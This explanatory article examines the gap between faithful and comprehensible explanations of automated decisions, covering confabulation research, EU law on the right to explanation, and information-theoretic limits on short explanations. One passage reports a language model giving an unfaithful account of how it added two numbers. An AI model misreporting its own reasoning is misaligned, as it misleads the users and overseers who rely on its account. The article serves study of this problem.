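# Faithful versus comprehensible explanations of AI decisions, and what transparency law can require

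## What makes an explanation of an AI decision faithful, and what makes it comprehensible?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output in a particular case. Banks, employers and public authorities score people with machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from past data rather than from a programmer. People who are refused usually want a reason, and in the European Union some have a right to one. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

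Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model's score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. The bank could explain the decision by giving the applicant the model's full calculation. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model with 250 decision trees. Each tree runs up to six yes-or-no tests on a payment, and the tests draw on 87 facts about it, including the device and the recent rate of payments. One score can therefore rest on 1,500 tests, and a print-out of the whole model would have up to 16,000 end points. A credit model built the same way would be no easier to read. Its print-out would be accurate, but hardly any applicant could work out from it why the loan was refused.

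The other possible answer is one plain sentence: "Your income is too low for the amount you asked for." The applicant understands this at once and knows what to do about it. But it may not be why the model refused the loan. Perhaps income hardly affected the score, and the refusal came from a short credit history combined with heavy credit card use. The employee who wrote the sentence may have chosen it because low income is a typical reason for refusing a loan.

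Cutting the print-out to about the length of the sentence requires explanation compression, which shortens an account of a decision until a person can use it but loses some information.

### Faithful, comprehensible, plausible

A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the model's decision. A comprehensible explanation is one that its intended reader can follow and act on. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

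An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. The print-out is faithful, but an ordinary applicant can neither follow it nor find it persuasive. If the bank wrote, "We refused you because you applied on a Tuesday; try again on a Wednesday", anybody could follow that and act on it, but nobody would believe it, and it would be false because the model never receives the day of the application. If the bank instead blamed "adverse interaction between revolving utilisation and file seasoning", a customer might find the explanation convincing without understanding it, and it could also be false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in medicine, where technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

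Plausibility and comprehensibility vary with the reader, whereas faithfulness depends only on how the explanation relates to the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it names every factor that made a real difference to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. It need not list every computation. Each stated reason must matter, so a reason that could be replaced with its opposite without changing the outcome does not belong. The outcome must depend on the stated reasons and not on some unmentioned factor, and the explanation must leave out nothing critical. The paper adds that the reasoning should be sound by normal standards, but it applies this condition loosely because a model can itself reason badly. This matters for the law because, if a model marked an applicant down for living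 in a certain postcode, the faithful explanation is "your postcode", however poor a reason that is.

Barez and colleagues also cite an example of an explanation that is comprehensible and plausible but not faithful. Researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and didn't mention the lookup.

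The now usual distinction between faithfulness and plausibility in machine learning comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They acknowledge that the terms are older, but complained that researchers were conflating the two ideas or not saying which they meant. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a component that learns from human-written explanations to write a justification for each decision. It learns what people would say, and nothing ensures that this matches what the model did.

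They also give a reason to worry about this. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than one the judge finds unconvincing and ignores.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and would make fewer mistakes, although every highlight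 misstates what the model relied on.

They accept that an explanation can be good enough without being perfectly faithful. An explanation approximates the model, so it will deviate from it somewhere, and they call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or group of similar cases, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

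### Reasons that people give afterwards

Post-hoc rationalisation means explaining a decision afterwards with reasons that did not produce it. Psychologists knew of it in people long before anyone looked for it in software. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which pair was of the best quality, and explained their choice. Position influenced their choices, and they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it could have played a part when asked directly.

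The same article reports people's explanations more fully for a second experiment. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. These statements may well have been true, but they do not account for the doubling.

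Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices without consulting any record of their own thinking. Instead, they report what would plausibly cause such a choice, and the report is correct if the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Philosophers and psychologists speak of confabulation, which *Stranger than Fiction* defines, following earlier work, as offering an answer one does not have access to, with no intention to deceive. In the first "choice blindness" experiment, which *Restoring sight in choice blindness* summarises, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, and the participants then explained the choice they had not made. They noticed the swap in only 13% of the trials.

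How far this generalises is in dispute. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the role of position to avoid looking silly, and that the studies used situations in which the two researchers expected people to be wrong. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contains the objection that the stocking case concerns the causes of a decision process, while introspection concerns the process itself. The strongest counter-evidence is in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine respects, then reported how much weight they had given to each respect. For homes, the reported weights correlated with weights estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies, and for films at 0.57. Participants also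 judged their own weights more accurately than outsiders did after seeing all their choices.

People often do know why they chose, then, at least when they are weighing features in front of them. But a listener cannot tell accurate reports from inaccurate ones by how they sound. Nisbett and Wilson could tell only because they could check the answers against the positions of the stockings. A model's account of itself also has to be checked against other evidence, whether or not models resemble people.

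### The kinds of explanation

Explanations of AI decisions come in several forms, and most of the evidence concerns one or another of these:

- A simplified rule is a short stand-in for the model, such as "refuse if income is under €30,000 and the credit history is shorter than two years".
- Feature weights attach a number to each input, or feature, to show how strongly it pushed this particular score up or down.
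- A counterfactual explanation states what change in a person's data would have changed the decision: "With €4,000 more income you would have got the loan."
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write down Pythagoras' theorem, work out the third side as 13, and add up to 30.
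- A description of activations puts a model's internal states into words. Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

Rules, feature weights and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, which means a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the decision. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful. It is a rationalisation only if the reasons it gives did not produce the decision.

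Researchers often measure explanations by agreement rate or simulatability. Agreement rate is the share of cases in which a simplified rule gives the same output as the model. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's output on other inputs. Both measures are useful, but neither is the same as faithfulness. If the poorer applicants in a town all live in two postcodes, a rule about income can agree with the model nearly every time even though the model uses postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating agreement as proof of faithfulness assumes that identical outputs come from the same reasoning.

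### Who reads an explanation, and what for

Whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on who is reading it. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), readers interpret even technically correct feature scores differently depending on their expertise, aims and background knowledge. *GFGE* (2026) adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible explanation automatically meets the reader's need.

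The affected person is the subject of the decision, here the loan applicant. According to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, such a person wants to see whether the decision is justified, detect errors or discrimination, complain, and decide whether to go to court. The deployer, in the AI Act's terms, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, here the bank. Its staff need to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which is the aim *Article 13* of the Act sets for the design of high-risk systems. This includes knowing when to overrule the output.

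Auditors check a system for fairness, risk and compliance with standards, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls for structured explanations that they can compare with those standards. A regulator may want to reconstruct a single decision long afterwards, and has the time and specialists to do so. Under the AI Act, authorities can obtain documentation and, on certain conditions, source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 74*). The 250 trees may be the right explanation for them. A court has to decide whether the refusal was lawful, and if it were given a false reason, it would not be judging the decision that was made.

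An explanation's purpose can even determine what counts as faithful. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give a hypothetical refusal in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Late payments raise the applicant's risk score by 3 points and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy card use raise it by 4, but only when they occur together. A common method of computing feature weights assigns 2 of those points to each, so a notice listing two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If that entry is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

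Whether this notice is faithful depends on what it claims to show. It accurately lists the factors with the largest shares in the score, but these are not the factors the applicant should check first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "be faithful" is an incomplete instruction until someone says what the explanation is for.

A legislator therefore has to decide whether to require an explanation and consider how far a single explanation can be both faithful to the model and comprehensible to the person it concerns. Where it cannot be both, the legislator has to decide what transparency law should require and for which reader.

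## What kind of explanation does EU law require?

EU law generally requires an explanation to be both faithful and comprehensible. The leading judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. The AI Act adds further duties, and two directives add more for consumer loans and platform work.

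### The GDPR's provisions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

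Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation, but recital 71 lists a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself. The binding provision is Article 15(1)(h), under which people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. BEUC notes that lawyers widely debated what right to an explanation these articles gave. The information might concern the individual decision or only describe the system in general terms.

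Article 12(1) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to answer in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The GDPR therefore explicitly required the answer to be comprehensible, but none of these provisions expressly required it to be faithful.

They also left a gap for companies that sell scores. A credit agency could argue that it only calculates a probability and that the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice closed most of this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling as holding that calculating the probability that someone will meet their payment commitments is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending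 a contract. The agency, which has the model, must then give the explanation, even if somebody at the lender signs the refusal. How much weight a lender must give a score before it draws on it "strongly" is still open to argument.

### The refused phone contract

A woman identified in court papers as CK wanted to take out or extend the €10 contract. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

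The agency lost in October 2019. By then it had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The Austrian Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the score was calculated. The agency gave her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then sued the city in the Administrative Court in Vienna.

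That court also found that the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency had given her a comprehensible account that apparently did not describe the decision at all, which is a worse problem than vagueness. She could notice this only because the account contradicted a result she already knew. If the agency had sent her a low score with an equally false reason, she would have seen nothing wrong in the letter.

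The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed a minimum:

- the personal data from which the agency had formed each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age band gets the same number of points.

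The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. In the fuller account by Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on the case, the list covers at least 25 comparable people and is not anonymised. The comparison cases matter because the agency could disclose a formula that it had not used. If CK could put the other people's data into the formula and get their recorded scores, she would have good evidence that it was the real one, but this check would also give her the credit data of at least 25 strangers.

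The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can find out whether the decision was actually based on it.

### What the Court decided

The Court began with the word "meaningful". In some language versions of the GDPR the corresponding word means useful or relevant, in others important, and in German and English it can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then considered the purpose of the right. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively comment on it or contest it. Drawing partly on Recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) itself gives "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person concerned.

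Paragraphs 58 to 66 of the judgment set out the requirements for the explanation. Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the specific result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so neither a typical reason for such refusals nor a correct description of some other calculation is enough. Paragraph 65 applies this standard to CK. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, the agency must explain how it arrived at the one it actually used, and explaining the difference is part of the "logic involved".

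Paragraph 59 also requires the explanation to be comprehensible. A controller cannot satisfy the right merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The print-out of 250 decision trees would fail this test, as would the core of the expert's list if the agency sent it on its own. The expert had thought that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the functions that turn her data into values. But the Court, citing guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, held that controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

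Under paragraph 61, a model's complexity does not relieve a controller such as a bank of the duty to explain, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court did not discuss what happens if a model is too complicated for any explanation to be both short and accurate. Its reasoning suggests that the controller bears that risk, because it chose the model and could have chosen a simpler one.

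Paragraph 62 contains the most practical guidance. For profiling like CK's, the national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For example, the agency might write that three more years at the same address would have lifted her score above the operator's threshold. Such an explanation is short and discloses no formula, and anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the address entry and rerunning the calculation.

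Providing a counterfactual does not guarantee compliance, however. The Court wrote that a national court "could" accept such information as transparent and intelligible, but it did not say that a counterfactual also describes the procedure actually applied. Arguably, it does so in part, since it correctly states how the real model responds to different data. But very different formulas can produce the same counterfactual, and a counterfactual about CK's address does not tell her whether her age or sex also lowered the score. If paragraph 61 means that she must be told every item of data the agency used, a single counterfactual is not enough.

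The Court only partly answered the Vienna court's question about verification. In paragraph 63, it said that people can already check whether their personal data are correct, because the opening words of Article 15(1) give them access to the data, and in paragraph 64 it added that CK can obtain the actual credit profile in the same way. But confirming that the agency has the right date of birth does not show that its explanation is true. The ruling in paragraph 66 covers the content and form of the explanation and does not require the controller to supply the means of testing it. CK has a right to a faithful explanation, but if the agency sends her another false one, she may have no way to tell.

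### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was that its algorithm was a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is secret and has commercial value for that reason, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Richard de la Tour wrote that the Austrian Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers accept that a profiling algorithm qualifies. An Austrian statute went further and generally barred access to personal data when that access would compromise a business or trade secret.

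The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The weighing also cannot leave the person with no information at all.

Under paragraphs 74 to 76, a controller that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and determines how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person's right to an effective legal remedy requires.

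The same case can therefore produce two explanations, a short one for the affected person and the full calculation for an official. This is sensible because an official with the formula, CK's values and the comparison cases could do the expert's check without sending CK anyone else's data. Data protection authorities already have the power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff are bound to secrecy.

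But the Court asks the official to decide how much CK may see, and does not expressly ask the official to compare the short explanation with the calculation. Richard de la Tour reports that the Vienna court had also pointed out that a person who never sees the details may be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision. Somebody also has to start the procedure, so if a controller sends a plausible explanation and claims no secret, and the recipient believes it, no official will look at the model.

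### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act places its main explanation duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three layers of duties. First, the provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance, mainly for the authorities (Article 11 and Annex IV). Second, the provider must give deployers instructions on what the system can and cannot do and how to interpret its output (Article 13), and must design the system so that people can oversee and override it (Article 14). Only the third layer gives the affected person an explanation, which the deployer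 must provide (Article 86).

In the loan example, Articles 13 and 14 give the applicant nothing directly, but the applicant still depends on them. A bank that bought its model can pass on only what the provider's tools and instructions let it find out. If the tools and instructions give only a score and a cut-off, the bank cannot honestly explain much.

Article 86 applies only when a deployer takes a decision based on output from an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

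Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this covers decisions that a person takes with a system's help. Suppose a loan officer reads a low score, looks through the file and refuses the loan. A faithful explanation has to describe how the score and the officer's judgment contributed to the refusal. The bank could use its records to explain the score's effect, for example that files below a certain score go to a refusal queue, where officers approve one in fifty. To explain the officer's judgment, it relies on the officer's own account, which may be no more accurate than the explanations given by the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings.

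Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that a person who can claim an explanation under the GDPR cannot claim a second one under the AI Act. CK's case would still be decided under the GDPR today.

BEUC nevertheless argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* should guide the interpretation of Article 86. Both laws concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". The Court also derived the content of the right from the law's purpose and from fundamental rights, and a court could do the same for Article 86. The argument is persuasive on faithfulness, since a false account of the system's role could hardly count as meaningful. But Article 86 covers the "main elements" of a decision, which seems to allow more omissions than the "procedure and principles actually applied".

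In January 2026 BEUC asked the EU for guidelines on Article 86. It wanted them to say that deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short deadline. Under BEUC's proposal, consumers should be able to request an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The guidelines should also clarify how Article 86 fits with the GDPR, so that people don't get contradictory explanations under different laws.

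BEUC's most ambitious demand concerns the content of the explanation, which should state the system's purpose, the types of data and the specific data used, any other inputs, and how these led to the outcome. It should also enable consumers to recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. Such an explanation would be useful in a complaint, but it would be long. Much of it would concern how the provider built and tested the system, which the deployer may not know and Article 86 does not mention. An authority can get these facts from the technical documentation more easily than a consumer can from a letter.

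### Whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not expressly postpone Article 86, although news of a "delay to the high-risk rules" could suggest that it did.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that date as unchanged. The Omnibus amended the exceptions in Article 113 to postpone Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the obligations of providers and deployers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Article 86 is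 in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither postpones it nor changes its text.

It is less clear that anybody can use the right in Article 86, because it depends on provisions that do not yet apply. Article 13 does not yet oblige providers to make systems interpretable for deployers. Article 26, which will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, is in Section 3 and also will not apply until December 2027. Until then, people may have a right to ask about a system but no right to be told that they are subject to it. A deployer could even argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. However, Article 86 itself refers to the list in Annex III, and the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

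The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before Chapter III starts to apply, the AI Act covers its operators, including deployers, only if the system later undergoes significant changes in design. Read literally, this means that a bank using an unchanged credit model from 2025 owes no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since the recital that explains it concerns suppliers who want to keep selling an existing type of system without new requirements or certification.

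A Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU about Article 86 early on. The Court's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) describes the dispute, in which a phone company claimed money from a customer on the basis of automatically generated invoices. The Sofia District Court asked whether the customer could demand to know which algorithm had calculated the invoices, and whether a judge could order the company to hand over its source code. The case was unlikely to clarify Article 86, because the article did not yet apply, as Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) pointed out, and phone billing is not among the uses in Annex III. The Sofia court later sent a second request in the same dispute, which the Court of Justice rejected as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 for lack of sufficient information, according to its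 notice of *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

### Consumer loans and platform work

For many people, two directives may matter sooner than Article 86. Directives take effect through the national laws that member states pass to implement them.

Under Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can request a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The assessment need not be fully automated, so the right also applies when a loan officer reads a score and then decides. The directive requires national rules to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation,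 so the directive will probably apply instead for most consumer loans.

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people such as couriers and drivers who get their work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it. Article 11 gives these workers a right to a plain-language explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons that led to the decision. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

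The contact person is an unusual feature that lets a courier ask specific questions, such as "Was it the late delivery on Friday?" Whoever writes an explanation on paper has to guess what the reader wants to know. A conversation can start short and become detailed only where the courier needs detail. But talking to someone does not make the answers faithful, and a contact person who knows only what a dashboard shows may improvise.

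Neither directive contains the words "actually applied", but a court could still derive the same requirement from the directives' purpose, as the Court of Justice did for much of the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The GDPR provisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI, which would amend the GDPR among other laws. It would rewrite Article 22 to permit automated decisions under the existing three conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse abusive access requests, including those made for purposes other than protecting personal data. The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* is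 part of the right of access, so a customer who requests an explanation to prepare a lawsuit might first have to argue about their motives.

The proposal is not law, so for now the text that the Court interpreted in 2025 remains in force. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament's negotiations had paused after disagreements within its largest group, the EPP.

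### From legal duties to properties of explanations

None of these laws names a method of producing explanations. An engineer who has to build one needs to know which properties it must have, and Sovrano and colleagues try to derive these from the AI Act. A legal expert among them read the relevant articles and recitals together with case law and commentary, and the team then translated each duty into requirements for an explanation:

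| Property of the explanation | Article 86 (affected person) | Articles 13–14 (deployer) | Article 11 and Annex IV (documentation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that influenced the output | required | preferable | required |
| Leaves out only factors that did not matter | required | required | required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | not required | required within reason | required |
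| Stays similar for similar cases | required | required | required |
| Resists deliberate manipulation | partly required | required | required |
| Uses few factors | required | not required | not required |
| Gives fine detail | not required | not required | required |
| Subject | single decision | both | whole system |

In the table, faithfulness and stability are necessary for every reader, while brevity matters only for the affected person and detail only for the documentation. This pattern is plausible, but the AI Act contains none of these terms, so the table is an expert reading of the law that a court might not share.

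The study rates ten common methods for each property on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the ratings, then revised all of them using the literature. They rescaled the ratings to 0–1, averaged them within the three groups of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and then averaged the groups. SHAP, which computes feature weights, ranks first for Article 86 with 0.8 overall, based on 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for using few factors. Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule that fixes the model's output, gets full marks for brevity but only 0.68 overall, because its rules can change from one run to the next.

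Sovrano and colleagues warn that these scores do not prove legal compliance. Averaging them also fits the law badly, because a high mark for brevity can make up for a low mark for faithfulness. If Article 86 follows *Dun & Bradstreet*, an explanation has to be both clear and faithful.

The table's requirements for Article 86 also conflict with each other. An explanation must leave out only factors that did not matter, but it must also use few factors. It can do both if three or four facts decided the case. But if 40 of the 87 facts in a model like the fraud detector affected the score, an explanation that leaves out only irrelevant facts has to list all 40. The conflict remains even though the study does not require the Article 86 explanation to cover the "full rationale", because the study defines that property as omitting no relevant factor, which is almost the same as leaving out only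 irrelevant ones. A lawyer could resolve the conflict by reading "main elements" as permission to drop the small contributions, though someone would then have to decide how small is small enough. Some researchers hold that certain legal demands on explanations are mathematically impossible to meet.

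## Why do short explanations of complex models lose accuracy?

The argument that an explanation of a complex model cannot be both faithful and comprehensible treats the explanation as a compressed copy of the model. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explaining as partly translation, from the language of computation into the language of a profession, and partly compression. Too much information overwhelms readers, so explanations cannot get much longer even as models keep growing. Only a complete list of the model's activations and parameters (the numbers it learned from data) would preserve everything that went into a prediction.

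Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that an explanation has to be short because people can read and remember only so much. They estimate that a person reading English at normal speed, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and a plain-text character takes about seven bits. A fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Reading its parameters, which are only numbers, would take seven years at that rate.

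Engineers who compress photographs face the same trade-off between length and accuracy, which rate-distortion theory describes. The rate is the number of bits they keep, and the distortion measures the number and severity of errors after decompression. As *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains, discarding more information gives a shorter file with more errors, and the rate-distortion curve shows the minimum number of bits needed for each level of error. *Zorro* (2021) applies this theory to graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items. It explains a prediction by selecting part of the input. To measure distortion, it keeps that part fixed, varies the rest, and checks how often the model's prediction stays the same.

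### Measuring length and error

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) develops the idea into a set of theorems. Rao treats a model as a function f that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The error is the difference between the outputs of f and g, measured either on average over the people the model scores or in the worst case.

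Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(g), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g. A text that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but Suzuki and Wang produce it with a one-line program, so its complexity is low. Two million coin tosses have no such pattern, and the shortest program for them practically has to contain the whole list. The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into another.

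A more serious drawback is that no general procedure can calculate K. Anyone can show that a function has a short program by writing one, but no general method can show that a shorter one doesn't exist.

Rao then defines two quantities for a model f:

- ε(k) is the least error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the shortest length at which an explanation can keep the error to δ or less.

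ε gives the least error possible at a given length, and κ gives the shortest length that achieves a given error. If some 500-bit explanation has an error of 5%, then ε(500) is at most 5% and κ(5%) is at most 500. Allowing more length never increases the least error, because the shorter explanations remain available. Rao also links κ to the rate-distortion curve from data compression. Apart from a constant, κ can't fall below that curve.

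### Most decision rules have no short description

Suppose a lender records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible profiles. A decision rule assigns "refuse" or "approve" to each profile, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

If an explanation is limited to 100 bits, or about 14 characters, there are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 possible texts, counting every length from zero to 100 bits. Each text can describe at most one rule, so fewer than one rule in 2⁹²³ has an exact description that short. A cleverer language could give short descriptions to different rules, but not to more than this fraction of them.

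A page of text is long enough to state any rule for a yes-or-no decision based on ten yes-or-no facts, because a table with one bit for each possible profile takes only 1,024 bits. Each additional fact doubles the table. With 20 facts it has over a million entries, and a page is too short for nearly all the possible rules.

An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed some errors. Suppose the lender had decided each of the 1,024 profiles by tossing a coin. According to rate-distortion theory, an explanation that may be wrong about a share D of them needs about 1,024 × (1 − H(D)) bits, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

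| Share of profiles that the explanation may get wrong | Approximate length needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 bits |
| 1% | 940 bits |
| 10% | 540 bits |
| 25% | 190 bits |
| 50% | almost none |

The last row needs almost no text because "refuse everyone" is right for about half the profiles.

Rao similarly proves that for nearly all random rules, any explanation much shorter than the full table is wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works for rules with ten facts and explanations of 100 bits, where the chance that a random rule has a more accurate explanation is below one in 2⁸³. But Rao claims the result for almost every length shorter than the full table, which is too broad. The proof fails at around 170 bits, and by the formula, about 190 bits are enough to reduce the error to a quarter.

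A model that has learned anything useful from data has regularities, which make a shorter description possible. The counting argument shows that no method can compress every model, but not how far a particular credit model can be compressed.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's complexity gap theorem applies to every model, random or not. If an explanation g is shorter than the shortest program for the model f by more than a constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

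The proof is by contradiction. Suppose g matched f on every input. Then g's programs would also compute f, but one of them is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible. An error-free explanation must therefore be about as long as the shortest exact description of the model.

This theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K. It proves that the explanation must contain an error, but not where the error is, how large it is, or whether any real person has the combination of facts that produces it. A model's complexity is also not the same as its size. The fraud-detection model with 250 trees has a very long print-out. If many of its trees repeat similar tests, a much shorter program might reproduce its decisions, but nobody can calculate the length of the shortest such program.

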